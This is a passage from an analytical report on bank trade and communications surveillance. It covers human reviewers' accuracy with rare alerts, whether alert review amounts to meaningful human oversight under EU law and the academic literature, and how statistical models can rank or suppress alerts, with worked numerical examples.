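Telling people to be more suspicious mostly lowers the amount of evidence they need before flagging a case. In the first experiment by Kunar and colleagues, volunteers without medical training searched 500 mammograms, of which 20 showed a cancer. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish images with cancer from those without did not change significantly. When other volunteers received false feedback about both kinds of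 error, they raised more false alarms without missing fewer cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced the number of targets people missed when searching for letters, but not when searching mammograms. Emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers.

Other remedies have had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues report that slowing people down did little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection. The only one that worked used bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms. Surveillance reviewers seldom get such feedback, though planted test cases, discussed in a later section, could provide it.

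Evidence on a second reader is more encouraging. In some experiments, having two people search the same image reduced the effect. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of abusive alerts, independently of the other. If both review every alert and either can escalate it, they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But in a bank, the senior investigator usually sees only what the first reviewer escalates. If the investigator also wrongly clears 30% of the abusive alerts they see, only 49% of all abusive alerts get through both reviews (0.7 × 0.7). The second check therefore removes false alarms but cannot recover alerts that the first reviewer wrongly closed.

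### Long shifts and unreliable alarms

In laboratory studies, people who watch for occasional signals also tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these studies are usually brief, so someone who looks away misses them for good. Mammograms and alerts stay on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so a reviewer who looks away can look again.

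This may be why the decline is less apparent in real screening. Kunar and colleagues cite *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that it may not occur there, perhaps because finding cancer matters to the readers. An earlier paper, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), did find a small change over a session in more than 170,000 cases read by seven people over four years. Their rate of calling women back for further tests was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The extra call-backs could have been cancers or false alarms, so the result does not show that accuracy declined.

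Reviewers may also learn to distrust the software. Alarm researchers use "cry wolf" to describe how people respond less to a warning system after many false alarms. Takáts used the phrase for banks that report too much, but here it refers to reviewers who start each alert expecting to close it. That expectation is almost always correct, and it does harm when it stops them from checking facts that would reveal an exception.

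A high rate of closed alerts does not show that this has happened, since careful and careless reviewers could both close 99.9% of a bank's alerts. The same difficulty arises in hospitals, where doctors override many of the warnings from prescribing software. Some overrides are mistakes, but others are correct because the doctor already knows about the risk or the warning does not apply to the patient. Someone has to examine the individual decisions to tell them apart.

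### Experiments with fraud analysts

The closest direct evidence from finance comes from two experiments in which the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's software scores each order for the risk of fraud, approves most orders and rejects the riskiest. Analysts mainly review the orders in between, where the software is least certain. The researchers knew which orders had turned out to be fraudulent, so they could measure the analysts' mistakes.

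*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used samples in which half of the orders were fraudulent, and analysts could only accept or decline each order. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the real fraud rate of 15% and also let analysts escalate an order to a senior colleague. In both experiments, analysts first reviewed orders using only the order details, then reviewed different orders with the software's score added.

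| | Jesus, no score | Jesus, with score | Amarasinghe, no score | Amarasinghe, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders in the sample | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Honest orders wrongly declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Average time per order | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

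Experienced analysts working with real data therefore missed at least half of the fraud. The cases were difficult because the software had already handled the easy ones, but the alerts that reach surveillance reviewers can be difficult too.

The analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud when it was more common, whereas people usually miss more cases when they are rare. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have expected roughly the real rate of fraud and judged the artificial sample accordingly. If so, habits from daily work influenced them more than the rate of fraud in the sample. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the option to escalate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

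The share of correct decisions is a poor measure when most cases are innocent. With fraud at 15%, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue, assuming that an approved fraud costs the retailer three times the order's value and that an honest customer brings future business. On that measure, the analysts lost 9.5% of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If honest and fraudulent orders were equally large, approving everything would have lost about 13%, so the analysts were still useful.

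The average times include ten minutes that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalated order to represent the senior colleague's work. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The analysts themselves seem to have spent around 40 seconds on each order with or without the score, much less than the three minutes for a message alert in the example above.

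### Scores, explanations and agreement

Showing people a machine's judgement can create automation bias, the tendency to accept that judgement even when other evidence contradicts it. With the fraud score, the share of correct decisions was 11 percentage points lower in the first experiment and almost six points higher in the second. Automation bias probably does not explain the first result, because the score was close to the middle for every order and so gave the analysts little to follow.

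Both experiments also tested explanations, which listed the six details that had contributed most to the score, such as the time since the customer's last purchase. In the second experiment, the explanations made the analysts slower without improving their decisions. The analysts still felt more confident, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions with explanations from LIME, a popular method, compared with 24% with the score alone.

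Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed the analysts deliberately useless explanations, based on details such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated these much lower than the real explanations, but their results were similar with both. However, they saw the useless explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore that part of the screen. A bank that asks reviewers whether a new tool helps them could therefore get very positive feedback even if the tool doesn't change their results.

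Jesus and colleagues also found that pairs of analysts made the same decision on 77% of the shared orders without the score and 63% with it. The 63% is no better than chance, because analysts classified about 77% of orders as legitimate, and two people who did so at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). But the percentages are consistent with only ten shared orders at each stage, or 30 comparisons between pairs. If so, agreement fell from 23 comparisons to 19, which could easily be due to chance.

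Experience may help less than one would expect. In an experiment on recognising money laundering, both experts and novices were overconfident, and the novices were right slightly more often. Both groups preferred false alarms to misses, so the pressure to avoid a miss may sometimes outweigh the tendency to dismiss rare events.

### What remains unmeasured for market abuse

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives market abuse analysts a set of alerts with known answers. There are therefore no public figures for what share of alerts about real abuse they wrongly close, how often two analysts agree, or how their accuracy changes with time per alert. Research on money laundering has a similar gap. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds that most earlier work concentrated on algorithms and compliance more than on how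 analysts make decisions.

Analysts' accuracy in spotting market abuse is difficult to measure, partly because researchers often can't establish which trades were abusive. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a cardholder usually disputes a fraudulent payment, but an insider who trades once and is never caught leaves a record that looks like luck. Researchers could use cases that ended in a conviction or fine, but those may be easier to recognise than cases that went undetected.

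The 30% miss rate among radiologists is not a reliable estimate for surveillance reviewers, because the tasks differ. A radiologist searches an image for something already in it, while the reviewer of the dentist's trade can see the profit at once and has to find out why the dentist bought. Extra time did little to help people find rare targets in laboratory studies, where the images contained no new information. But a surveillance reviewer with another 20 minutes can listen to a phone call or check a relative's account, which could change the answer.

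Requiring reviewers to write a reason for closing each alert probably helps as well, since they have to find at least one. It helps less if they can paste the same sentence into every record. Rechecking closed alerts would address missed cases directly, and 70% of the firms in 1LoD's survey have staff dedicated to testing or quality assurance. The survey does not show how many closed alerts those staff recheck.

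The laboratory results probably apply better to messages than to trades. A three-minute message review is closer to the pace of the fraud experiments, and reading message after message for a few suspicious words is something like a visual search. For a complex trade alert, the greater risk may be that the reviewer sees all the relevant facts but accepts a weak explanation.

A bank could measure part of this itself by giving the same alerts to two reviewers, but it would have to choose the measure carefully. If each reviewer escalated one alert in 1,000 at random, they would still agree on 99.8% of alerts, because both would close nearly all of them. The bank would learn more by checking how often both reviewers escalated an alert that at least one of them had escalated.

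## Whether alert review is real human oversight

A surveillance team has to judge both whether a flagged trader did something wrong and whether the software flags the right activity. People call both human oversight, but an analyst who only opens and closes alerts is judging only the traders. Judging the software requires information about the activity it did not flag and the authority to change its rules, and the analyst usually has neither.

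### Judging the trader and judging the software

The invented bank with 1,000,000 trades illustrates the difference. Its software made 9,940 mistakes by flagging 9,920 innocent trades and missing 20 abusive ones. A perfect analyst who reviewed all 10,000 alerts would recognise every false alert, which is 99.8% of the software's mistakes. But the analyst would find none of the 20 missed trades, where abuse went undetected.

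Recognising a false alert does not prevent the next one. If an analyst closes an alert on a pension fund that buys shares in all 100 companies in an index, the same rule may flag the fund again when new contributions arrive. Someone has to change the rule, usually a calibration or modelling team. At some of the banks that 1LoD describes, compliance also approves any change that could weaken monitoring.

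*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that separates the two jobs. The "task layer" is the work that people and software do together, such as reading a brain scan. The "oversight layer" is the people who monitor that work and intervene when it goes wrong. Some correct single outputs in real time. Others carry out "systemic oversight", watching results over a longer period and recalibrating or redesigning the system.

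In this framework, finding out whether a client traded on inside information belongs to the task layer. An analyst who closes a false alert also corrects a single output, so the same person can work in both layers. Systemic oversight requires someone to examine many alerts together, as well as activity that raised none. A reviewer contributes to it by telling the calibration team that a rule keeps flagging the same fund, but only if the team acts on it.

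Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, defines "oversight" more broadly. Laux counts anyone whose judgement can change a system's initial decision, such as moderators who decide whether to remove social media posts that software has flagged. Alert reviewers are in much the same position. By this definition, alert review is clearly human oversight, but only of flagged cases, because reviewers have no chance to disagree when the software doesn't flag a trade.

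### What the law requires

Four EU laws set standards for human involvement that could apply to alerts, but only the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2016/957 clearly covers market abuse alerts. It requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in monitoring for and identifying suspicious orders and trades, and regular training for the staff involved.

The regulation does not define "appropriate". It describes alerts as signs of activity that requires further analysis, but does not explicitly require a person to read every alert. The European Union (2025) used the same phrase in its market abuse standards for crypto-assets. Britain kept its own version of the 2016 rules, which appears in the FCA's *Article 3 Prevention, monitoring and detection* (2016).

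The regulation's requirement for "human analysis" applies to trades, so a firm could meet it with analysts who never question an alert threshold. Other provisions cover the software. A firm must regularly assess its surveillance arrangements, with at least an annual audit and internal review, and update them when necessary. If it buys alerts from an outside provider, it must keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work and have direct access to information about how the provider generates them. According to the preamble, records of closed cases also help firms refine their systems.

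The regulation also limits what a firm can delegate, and to whom. A firm may delegate the monitoring and identification of suspicious trades to another company in its group, but an outside provider may only analyse data and generate alerts. Read literally, this prevents an outside company from deciding for the firm whether a trade is suspicious, which could matter for vendors that offer to replace first-level reviewers with software.

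Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed, but it applies only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop the system.

Much of trade surveillance probably falls outside the Act. According to the Act's preamble, software that only executes rules written by people is not an AI system, and software running the illustrative rules for insider dealing and spoofing fits that description. A model that learns what normal trading looks like probably is an AI system. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include market abuse surveillance, so a bank that uses such a model only on its clients' trades can probably treat it as lower-risk.

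Surveillance of a bank's own staff is a harder case, because the list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. A model that reads traders' chats monitors their behaviour, but the bank could argue that it is looking for crimes, not evaluating anyone's work. That argument is weaker if the bank also uses the tool to monitor workplace culture, as some banks in 1LoD's survey do, or consults its results when setting bonuses. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but never those that profile individuals, and a model that scores each trader's behaviour probably profiles them.

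The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, which gives banks more time to settle the question. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the whole Act should be in effect in 2028.

Even where Article 14 applies, it may change little in practice. Alert reviewers already override the software whenever they close an alert. Laux, writing about the Commission's original proposal, objected that it required effective oversight without giving much guidance on how to achieve it. Checking compliance is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with experiments,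 which take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that a bank's analysts have had training and can close or escalate an alert. Testing whether they recognise insider dealing would require giving them cases with known answers.

Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, sets a separate standard for money laundering. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows firms to make decisions using automated systems, including AI. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

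That list does not include closing an alert or filing a SAR, so Article 76 does not by itself prevent a bank from closing money laundering alerts automatically. It does not govern STORs, but it could still affect a client whom the bank suspects of insider dealing if an automated system decided that the bank should end the relationship because the client might be laundering the profits.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An alert waiting for an analyst has no such effect, but an automatic freeze on a client's account with no human review probably would. A bank could not avoid the rule by having an employee approve every freeze without reading the case. EU data protection authorities, whom Laux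 quotes, have said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

Article 22 protects people from wrongful action against them, but it offers no remedy when a bank wrongly closes an alert, because the only person who knows about the mistake may be the insider who benefits from it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, requiring human involvement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets the agencies and vendors responsible for them avoid accountability. Front-line staff may then get the blame for harm that began with the system's design.

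Green had in mind decisions such as whether to release a defendant, where a careless official may approve whatever the software recommends. Surveillance analysts, whether careful or careless, instead dismiss almost every trade the software flags as possibly abusive. But they accept by default that the trades it did not flag are fine, because they never see them.

The harm also falls on different people. A defendant who suffers because an official approved a mistaken risk score may be able to appeal, but when an analyst wrongly closes an alert, the investors who traded with the insider are harmed and are unlikely to find out.

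As a remedy, Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. A bank could adopt part of this by showing its regulator test results for its analysts and software before relying on them. Public review would be riskier, since a manipulator who knew the alert thresholds could stay below them.

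### Who can oversee the software

Green's objection is about policies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions an individual must meet to reduce the risks from a system. The person needs causal power, meaning that their actions can make a difference, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to choose the right action. They also need self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

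The table applies these conditions to oversight of the software. The entries describe a typical bank, and practice varies.

| | First-level reviewer | Senior investigator | Calibration team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can suggest changes | Can suggest changes with more authority | Can change rules, often with approval |
| Epistemic access | Sees false alerts but no misses | Sees a few misses that colleagues report | Sees misses only if it looks for them |
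| Self-control | Hard to sustain in repetitive work | Easier, with fewer and more varied cases | Depends on having time for the work |
| Fitting intentions | Speed targets may get in the way | The main interest is in the case | May also be under pressure to cut alerts |

First-level reviewers are better placed to judge whether a flagged trader broke the law. They have causal power, because closing an alert usually ends the matter. They can also get the information they need, such as recorded calls and past trades, if they have time to look. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as one of the things that undermine oversight, and three minutes per message leaves little time to search.

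Their account of self-control fits alert review rather well. They give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. An analyst who closes message alerts all day is busier but has similar difficulty staying attentive.

Most analysts presumably want to catch abuse, but their employer can give them reasons to hurry. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. In surveillance, the equivalent is a target for the number of alerts closed. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may avoid overriding a system if they would have to write a report about it. If closing an alert takes two lines and escalating it takes a page, analysts have a reason to close it.

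As overseers of the software, first-level reviewers are close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "mere observer". Giving reviewers a form for suggesting rule changes does not help if nobody reads their suggestions. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give the person influence.

Senior investigators have more time and sources of information for each case. Their power to change the outcome depends on who has the authority to file a report. If the head of a trading business has a say in that decision, a well-founded case against an important client could be dropped. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager has to choose the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness.

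Unlike first-level reviewers, investigators can also check whether the software flagged something odd that a trader or salesperson reported, which is how Firm B discovered its coding mistake. But a bank cannot rely on traders and salespeople to notice what its software misses, and insider dealing by a client may look ordinary to the person who takes the order.

**Calibration teams** are the best placed of the three to oversee the software, although they do not decide individual cases. Even so, a purchased system may not allow the change they want, or another department may refuse to approve it. The employees who wanted to lower U.S. Bank's thresholds had the knowledge and the right intentions but lacked the causal power to make the change.

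A team that does not sample unflagged activity relies on first-level reviewers' decisions to judge how well its alert rules work. If reviewers wrongly closed every true alert from an insider-dealing rule, the rule would appear to produce only false alerts. The team might then raise the rule's threshold, and the software could miss more insider dealing.

Staff time is another constraint. In 1LoD's survey, 69% of firms had no more than a tenth of their message surveillance staff working on transformation projects, and 48% said the same of trade surveillance. Calibration differs from transformation, but both need staff who are also needed to review daily alerts. A calibration team may also have to reduce the number of alerts and improve detection at the same time, and only the reduction is easy to see.

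Research in medicine also supports giving this work to someone other than the front-line user. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which asking physicians to make their own assessment did not improve their oversight of an AI system. It suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. A calibration team has the same advantage over a reviewer who sees one alert at a time.

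### Sensitivity and the evidence needed to act

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for errors in a system's output. Sensitivity is a person's ability to detect errors, and response bias is their readiness to report them. The theory leads to a different recommendation for each of the three roles.

A first-level reviewer may be very good at telling false alerts from true ones but cannot detect the trades that the software missed. Training, longer reviews and a lower bar for escalation would not change that. Only information about unflagged trades would help, and Gaube and colleagues make the availability of information their first precondition for monitoring.

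For a senior investigator, response bias may matter more. Two investigators could understand a case equally well and still disagree on whether it amounts to reasonable suspicion. AFME found such differences between firms. An agreed standard with worked examples might remove these differences, but more training in markets would not.

The calibration team has to decide how much evidence justifies changing a rule. If it rewrites a rule after every missed case, it will often react to a coincidence, but a bank learns of so few misses that waiting for 20 similar ones may take many years. The decision is hard to make well without a way to produce more evidence, such as running known cases through the software.

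### The case that review is a formality

In its 2019 account for Informa Connect, PwC called surveillance teams "alert resolution factories" and asked whether they could ever investigate millions of alerts effectively. The 17 banks surveyed averaged about 2.35 million alerts each that year. A bank with that many alerts and nearly 50,000 analyst hours a year, the average in PwC's newer survey, would have about 76 seconds per alert, which is too little time to examine a client's trading history, calls and connections. This estimate combines two surveys several years apart, and software now removes many message alerts before anyone reads them.

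PwC advises banks on surveillance, so it has an interest in recommending changes, but its argument does not depend on that interest. An analyst who has to clear a queue will tend to look for the quickest acceptable reason to close each alert. The bank can then truthfully report that a person reviewed every alert, but this is little evidence that anyone would have noticed insider dealing.

The claim that staff review every alert can be true even when the software has failed completely. Firm A's software produced no insider-dealing alerts for three years, and the firm could still have made this claim truthfully about that period. This is very close to Green's concern that human involvement gives a false sense of security.

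Reviewers may also take the blame for faults they could not correct. In hindsight, whoever reviewed Dinosaur Merchant Bank's alerts on the size of a client's orders should perhaps have looked for news about the company, but they did not choose the five-day window that made the insider-dealing rule miss the trading. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, knowledge and self-control. On that view, an analyst who carelessly closes an alert is responsible for that mistake, but not for the alerts that a badly chosen threshold prevented.

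The enforcement record is somewhat reassuring on this point. In the cases described earlier, the authorities penalised firms and, at U.S. Bank, a senior executive who could have changed the system. They did not penalise any first-level analysts. The record does not cover discipline inside banks, which outsiders rarely see.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily clarify who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. A bank with a first-level reviewer, an investigator and a quality-assurance team has the same problem if each assumes another will catch mistakes.

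### The case that review is worthwhile

The EU institutions' data protection regulator, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Alert review meets that standard in at least one respect. Reviewers at the 17 banks in PwC's survey reduced about 11 million alerts from Europe, the Middle East and Africa to about 917 reports to regulators. Without review, the banks would have had to report every alert or find another way to choose among them. Review also protected a very large number of innocent clients from being reported, even if reviewers sometimes cleared a guilty one.

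Some of the reports lead to penalties, as in the Bidstack case, where someone had to decide that the purchase looked suspicious. In the foreword to 1LoD's survey, the FCA's Richard Littlechild describes human expertise and judgement as vital and technology as "an enhancer, not a replacement".

Written reasons allow others to correct an analyst's decisions. A firm must keep its analysis of suspicious activity for five years, so an auditor or regulator can later ask why an analyst cleared a client. The records also help when a client trades suspiciously again, because activity that did not justify a report by itself may do so as part of a pattern, as the European Commission points out. Both uses depend on the quality of the analyst's notes.

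Monitoring may also deter abuse. A trader who expects compliance to read the office chat may decide not to pass on a tip, though they may instead pass it on from a personal phone. Deterrence depends on what people believe about surveillance, so it could work even while a data feed is broken, as long as nobody outside compliance knows. Deterrence and poor detection would both reduce the number of STORs, so alert records cannot show how much abuse monitoring deters.

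Surveillance heads are mostly satisfied with the results, and 93% told 1LoD that they were confident of detecting future abuse. They know their systems better than any outsider, and some have seen those systems catch real cases. The 22% who answered "no" to another question in the survey do not directly contradict them, because that question was about their budget.

The 93% is still a self-assessment by the people who run the function, and some of their other answers cast some doubt on it. In the same survey, 71% said fragmented, inconsistent or poor data was the biggest hindrance to their systems' effectiveness. If the same firms answered all these questions, at least 64% were confident of detecting abuse while naming data as their main obstacle, and at least 15% were confident while saying they lacked the budget.

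These answers can be consistent, since a surveillance head may think that the current system is good enough and that better data would improve it. But confidence based on the alerts a system produces can be badly mistaken, as Firm B's was, because those alerts don't show what the system missed.

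## Ranking, filtering and closing alerts with statistical models

A bank can keep its detection rules and use a statistical model to score the alerts they produce. Analysts read the highest-scoring alerts first, and the bank checks only a sample of the lowest-scoring ones or closes them automatically. Tests on money laundering data from real banks suggest that this can remove a third or more of the work, while missing some real cases. There is much less evidence that this works for market abuse, partly because banks have so few known cases from which to build a model.

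### From features to a cut-off

The bank first describes each past alert with features, which are facts that a computer can compare. For the dentist who bought shares before a takeover, these might include the size of the purchase relative to the dentist's usual trades and the number of days before the announcement. The bank then labels each past alert, usually by whether analysts closed or reported it. A learning program looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups and uses them to score new alerts. The score often estimates the probability that analysts would report the alert. Finally, the bank chooses a cut-off score and does not fully review alerts that fall below it.

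Suppose one alert in 125 points to real abuse, so the odds before scoring are 1 to 124. A very simple model might adjust those odds with three invented features:

| Feature | Multiplies the odds by | Dentist | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold other holdings to pay for the purchase | 5 | Yes | No |
| Had never bought a single company's shares before | 4 | Yes | No |
| Bought at least 50 different shares that day | 0.02 | No | Yes |
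| Odds of abuse after scoring | | 20 to 124 (14%) | 1 to 6,200 |

The same rule produced both alerts, but the dentist's now goes near the top of the queue and the pension fund's near the bottom. A real model also has to allow for overlap between features, since someone buying a single company's shares for the first time may well have to sell something else. Many studies therefore use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

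*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to use the score. Prioritisation ranks the alerts, and suppression removes the low-scoring ones. If analysts never reach the end of a ranked queue, the bank has in effect suppressed the remaining alerts without deciding to.

### Real cases below the cut-off

The invented bank with 1,000,000 trades had 10,000 alerts, of which 80 were real. Suppose its model's scores follow a bell curve for each group, with an average of 0 for false alerts and 2 for real ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The table shows the effect of raising the cut-off.

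| False alerts closed automatically | Alerts left to review | Real cases left | Alerts per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 80 | 125 |
| 50% | 5,038 | 78 | 65 |
| 80% | 2,054 | 70 | 29 |
| 90% | 1,053 | 61 | 17 |
| 95% | 547 | 51 | 11 |

Closing the first half of the false alerts loses only two real cases. Raising the share of false alerts closed from 90% to 95% removes about 500 more alerts and loses ten real cases.

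If a review costs £10 and an average miss costs £20,000, as earlier, the bank should close an alert without review only when its chance of being real is below 1 in 2,000. About a third of the alerts here meet that threshold. Closing 80% would save about £79,000 in reviews but miss ten real cases, at an expected cost of about £200,000.

That calculation assumes analysts would have recognised every real case. Suppose that, with 10,000 alerts to read, they recognise only 60% of the 80 real cases, or 48. If the bank closes 80% of the false alerts and keeps all its analysts, they have almost five times as long for each remaining alert. They need to recognise 69% of the 70 remaining real cases to match the earlier 48. This seems achievable for trade alerts, where more time allows an analyst to listen to a call or check a connected account. The case for automatic closing is therefore stronger if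 the bank spends the saved time on the remaining alerts than if it cuts staff.

### Older tests on real bank data

The best-documented tests on real alerts are several years old and concern money laundering. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They had 28,167 training transactions from April 2014 to June 2016, of which DNB had reported 603 to the authorities. The rest were alerts that DNB had investigated but not reported, and a random sample of transactions that had raised no alert. To compare several versions of their gradient-boosted model fairly, they trained each on 13,782 transactions. The main version used about half of each kind of unreported transaction.

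The model used about 1,100 features. Most summarised the sender's and receiver's transactions over the previous two months, for example by giving the largest amount in each currency. Others covered the customer's background and the outcomes of earlier alerts.

They then tested it on 4,967 transactions from the second half of 2016, including 2,557 alerts, of which DNB had reported 147. The table gives their percentages as approximate numbers of transactions. The second column assumes that DNB would find 95% of the reportable transactions by checking 95% of its alerts, and 80% by checking 80%.

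| Reported transactions found | Checks under DNB's process | Checks with the model | Reduction | Reported transactions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,429 | 1,565 | 36% | 7 |
| 80% | 2,046 | 1,008 | 51% | 29 |

The model ranked both alerts and ordinary transactions, and ordinary ones are easier to dismiss. Given a random reported transaction and a random unreported one, it scored the reported one higher 91% of the time. Among alerts alone, this fell to 82%, compared with 92% for the invented model in the previous example. If that example's bell curves overlapped enough to give 82%, closing half of the false alerts would also close about eight of the 80 real cases instead of two.

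Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better results in production, because a real bank has a much higher proportion of ordinary transactions. The bank would probably have to check a smaller share of its transactions, but it might not have fewer to check. If the model ranked one ordinary transaction in 1,000 above the cut-off, a bank with a million transactions a day would have 1,000 more to check daily. A bank avoids this problem if it scores only the alerts it already has.

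Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Feedzai, scored only existing alerts. Their data came from an unnamed bank and covered about half a million flagged transfers over a year. Fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts were suspicious. Using each account's own transfers, their best model kept close to 80% of the suspicious accounts while removing 80% of the false positives. Adding the number of other accounts that each account and its neighbours dealt with raised the share of suspicious accounts it kept by 11.6 percentage points, to just over 90%.

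If 300 of 10,000 flagged accounts were suspicious, analysts would have about 2,200 left to review, and the bank would miss up to 30 of the suspicious ones. The same performance in market abuse surveillance would improve PwC's ratio from one report per 12,000 alerts to about one per 2,700. Analysts would read far fewer alerts but would still close nearly all of them.

In *Qualifying and raising anti-money laundering alarms with deep learning*, Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) worked with Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and considered using models both to judge existing alerts and to raise new ones. Judging existing alerts alone can reduce analysts' work, but it cannot find anything the bank's rules missed.

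PwC's 2019 brochure *Organising your surveillance capabilities* gives an example from message surveillance in which reviewers started with the search terms that had most often led to relevant items. They found 275 relevant items after reading 2,500, compared with 13,000 when they treated all terms as equally important. The brochure advertises PwC's services and gives no source for the example.

Banks have been slow to adopt more advanced models for trade surveillance. In 1LoD's 2026 survey, no firm had fully embedded AI in this work, and only 4% (probably one firm) were building and deploying it. 52% were running pilots and 44% were still doing research. Some banks may already use simpler models that they don't call AI, since 1LoD notes that many trade surveillance scenarios include machine learning.

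### Test data with too many suspects

Much of the newest research uses artificial data, because banks can rarely share their customers' records. Artificial data also come with the correct label for each case, but a model can perform far better on them than it would in a bank.

Half of the alerts from the hybrid quantum model of Mehta and colleagues were correct, but a fifth of the accounts in their test were suspicious. The table keeps the model's recall of 60% and its false-positive rate of 15%, and changes only the share of suspicious accounts:

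| Suspicious accounts | Correct alerts per 100,000 accounts | False alerts per 100,000 accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test | 12,000 | 12,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 600 | 14,850 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 14,985 | 0.4% |

If one account in 1,000 were suspicious, the same model would therefore produce about 250 alerts for each suspicious account it caught. Mehta and colleagues warn that precision would fall at lower rates of abuse, but they also describe their results as roughly ten times better than rule-based monitoring, in which fewer than one alert in 20 is correct by industry estimates. That comparison is unfair because flagging every account in their data would be correct 20% of the time, already four times the industry figure.

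The labels are also unusual because the researchers marked as suspicious everyone who took part in their simulated price-inflation schemes, including the victims who bought near the peak price. A bank might want to identify those victims, but it would not want to report them for manipulation. Some of the 24 accounts that the model correctly flagged may therefore have belonged to victims.

Gradient-boosted trees, a non-quantum model, performed best in the study. They flagged 31 of the 40 suspicious accounts in the test and 30 of the 160 innocent ones. If one account in 1,000 were suspicious, their precision would also be about 0.4%.

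*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) used artificial data with a more realistic share of crime, about one laundering transaction in 840. Its results show how a bank could improve precision by giving up most of its detection:

| | Alerts | Laundering transactions caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple rules | about 150,000 | 525 of 1,697 | 0.35% | 31% |
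| Gradient-boosted model | 72 | 64 of 1,697 | 89% | 4% |

The rules flagged very large transactions and transfers between banks in different places. Replacing them with the model would remove nearly all of the false alerts, but the bank would catch 461 fewer laundering transactions. A lower cut-off would catch more laundering but would also raise more false alerts. A precision figure such as 89% therefore doesn't show what share of the crime a model catches.

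### The label problem

The bigger difficulty with real data is that a bank rarely finds out whether a customer it reported was guilty. Jullum and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict which transactions DNB would report, not which ones involved money laundering. They considered this the right target, since a bank's legal task is to report suspicion. But it means the model learns from analysts' decisions, including the wrong ones.

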